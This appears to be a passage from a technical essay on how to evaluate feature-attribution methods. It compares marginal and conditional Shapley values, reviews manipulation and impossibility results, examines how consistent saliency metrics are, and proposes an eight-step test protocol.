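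| Model | Marginal credit for x1 and x2 | Conditional credit for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x2 | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| AND | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| OR | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

The conditional values are the same in every row because the four models agree on all the data. The marginal values separate x1 from x2 but not AND from OR. A feature gets credit when it is added second under AND and first under OR, and averaging over the two orders hides this difference. Attributions can therefore be true to the model without showing how it works.

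In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they test an example of each kind. They recommend marginal values for explaining a refused loan, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model. They trained a logistic regression on loan records and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average, in order of attribution. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when marginal values determined the order. But in a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change caused by setting it to its average, so marginal values were almost bound to do better on this test.

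Their other example is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes the model did not use. But Chen and colleagues found that marginal values worked about as well for this purpose when they trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

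*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against querying unrealistic inputs and offers two ways to estimate conditional values. However, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that both estimates can be manipulated. They trained a network to predict income with a deliberate bias based on sex, then reversed the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs only. Over 99% of test predictions stayed the same, but the marginal importance of sex fell sharply. Its conditional importance also fell by more than half, because conditional values can depend on rare inputs and on imperfect estimates of what is realistic.

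Their alternative multiplies the model's output f by the probability density p of the input, so unrealistic inputs have almost no effect. With this method, the importance of sex hardly changed. But Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that the method explains f·p instead of f. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables and f is exp(x1²/2), multiplying by p cancels x1, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit.

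Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs show this effect on a proxy score. They compared their method, designed to explain f·p, with ordinary Shapley values, designed to explain f. Their method had a better deletion score when they measured f·p (0.207 against 0.27, where lower is better), but a worse one when they measured f (0.549 against 0.504).

Taufiq and colleagues instead set features as in the marginal version but discard any resulting input that falls outside the data. This protects the explanation from manipulation through the model's outputs on those inputs. In the toy example, however, this method gives each feature an attribution of ¼ in all four models, because the models differ only in their outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), which are discarded.

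*GRANITE* (2026) tries to reconcile the two versions by dividing the data into regions where they nearly agree. That can help when features are only partly related, but here each region would contain a single point, leaving nothing to explain. Correlated features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated two correlated features with slightly different true effects. Their ranking flipped at a rate of 0.479 with marginal values and still 0.337 with a software setting meant to account for the dependence, though that setting only approximates conditional values.

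A reasonable test for a proxy task that uses unusual inputs is whether the model could receive them in practice. If an applicant corrects one entry in a credit record and a related entry stays the same, the bank's model may receive a combination absent from its training data, and its output for that combination matters to the applicant. But nobody will submit a photograph with half its pixels painted grey, so the output for that image matters only as evidence about how the model treats ordinary photographs.

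The dispute also affects planted answer keys. A suppressor variable has no statistical link to the label but helps a model cancel out a disturbance, as x3 did in the model x2 − x3. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that background lighting could play this role in a photograph. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit for suppressors as an error to reduce. This makes sense when the goal is to find features linked to the label, but when the goal is to find what the model uses, an answer key that leaves out x3 would penalise a correct attribution.

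*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) recommends comparing methods only if they share a definition of an irrelevant feature. For example, if x1 and x2 each predict the label perfectly and the model is f = x1, then x2 is irrelevant to the model's output but relevant to predicting the label. If a relevant feature must add information about the label that the other features lack, neither x1 nor x2 is relevant. ROAR comes close to this last definition, while marginal Shapley values use the first, which depends only on the model's function.

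### Why one score is not enough

Standard scores can disagree even when every query is legitimate. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model of four on/off features whose output never falls when a feature is switched on. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions serve as predictions of the four individual drops:

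| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | −19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | −13 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | −14 |

Each attribution does best on one score. The first predicts the individual drops perfectly, yet its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The scores disagree because they test different claims, not because of measurement error that a better experiment could remove. The claims are that the numbers predict changes in the output, that the output depends on the chosen features, or that those features are enough to support it. You can't tell from a heat map which claim is intended. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on what people will use the explanation for.

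Suppose a bank proposes to explain each refused loan with a notice listing the two features that have the largest Shapley values. For one applicant, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so the notice lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had the applicant's credit use wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

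Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone can also give the wrong answer. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would drop off the list. The law doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. The choice of comparison is clearer, because the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an especially strong applicant.

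An attribution can also pass a removal test without helping to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

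Suppose two models each take one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises by 3 per unit until x = 0.5 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1. Replacing x with 0 lowers both outputs by 1, which matches the attribution. But a small increase in x would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, so a user can't learn from the attribution whether a small increase would raise the output.

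Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for nearly any question about a model's behaviour near an input, provided the model is flexible enough and the baseline includes values further away. Whatever rule a user applies to the attributions, its worst-case rate of correct detections can't exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing. For small enough changes to the input, a user can answer the question from the gradient.

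Because a worst case may be rare, there is also a result about averages. For the models ax<sup>n</sup> − x with a random a, the sign of a complete attribution at x = 1 is supposed to be wrong at least a quarter of the time. As stated, the result omits a condition on the baseline. When n = 2, the sign is wrong about 30% of the time if the baseline averages zero, but only about 1% of the time if the baseline is fixed at 0.87.

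Their experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. On eight datasets, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

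One recommendation is to define the end task first and then, where possible, query the model directly. By one estimate, about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not for an open-ended search.

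### Whether the scores are consistent

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing, where a good test should give similar results when different people administer it. They treated each image as a separate examiner and asked whether the images agreed on the ranking of attribution methods. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

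α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

One study tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It used alpha to measure how closely the images agreed on the ranking of the methods. The highest alpha for any removal score was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The images agreed most about the edge detector, and without it the highest alpha fell to 0.37. An average over thousands of images can therefore have a small margin of error and still be a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image.

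A score can be right even when agreement is low, since different methods may be better for different images, and it can be wrong even when agreement is high. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, likewise treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

Tomsett and colleagues also found that the edge detector was among the best methods when they removed the least important pixels first. The detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information. When they removed the most important pixels first, the ranking roughly reversed.

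For individual SHAP maps, the average drop in confidence when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of 0.77 with the average drop when the least important were removed first. A large drop is good in the first case and bad in the second, so maps that score well under one removal order tend to score badly under the other. The correlation probably arises because some images lose confidence easily, whichever pixels the evaluator removes. Subtracting the drop for a random ranking of the same image would help correct for this.

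### A test protocol

An evaluator could combine these checks in the following order:

1. State the claim. Write down who will use the explanation, what they will take it to mean, and whether unusual inputs matter for that use. If a manageable number of direct queries would answer the question, run them instead.
2. Fix the model. Test the same weights that users will get, and keep the test inputs from the developer. If the developer has not finished the model, ask for training on masked inputs. Otherwise, leave the model alone and report how unusual the queries are.
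3. Choose the queries. Pick replacement values that match the claim, and measure how far the altered inputs are from the training data. Set the passing margins for the remaining steps now, before seeing any results.
4. Try the score on a known answer. Train one model that needs a planted feature and another that ignores it, and confirm the difference by adding the feature to new inputs. The score should favour a map of the feature for the first model only.
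5. Run the controls. These should include an edge detector, a ranking that starts from the centre of the image, and random masks that are as solid as those from the real maps. Also score blurred copies of each map. If a control comes close to the real methods, the score can't be used to rank them.
6. Look for leaks. If the test trains a network on masked inputs, train another one on the masks alone. It should do no better than guessing.
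7. Attack the score. Search directly for high-scoring maps, with at least as much computation as a competitor might use, and repeat the search on a blank input. The score fails if it rises while the maps get worse on the planted feature, or if the blank input produces confident predictions.
8. Compare the methods. Use fresh images and several training seeds, and report how often the images agree on the ranking as well as the average. If the claim has more than one part, report a separate score for each part.

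Randomising a model's weights is another useful control in step 5, but the result depends on the task. If an image contains one centred object, an attribution method may highlight that object for both the trained and the random model. Yona and Greenfeld therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original check, highlighted the right object for the trained model and both objects for the random one.

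Evaluators would need to repeat step 7 as search methods improve, because a score that has withstood every attack so far may still fail a later one. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion score in 2018, and Zhang and McMillan published their attack on it seven years later.
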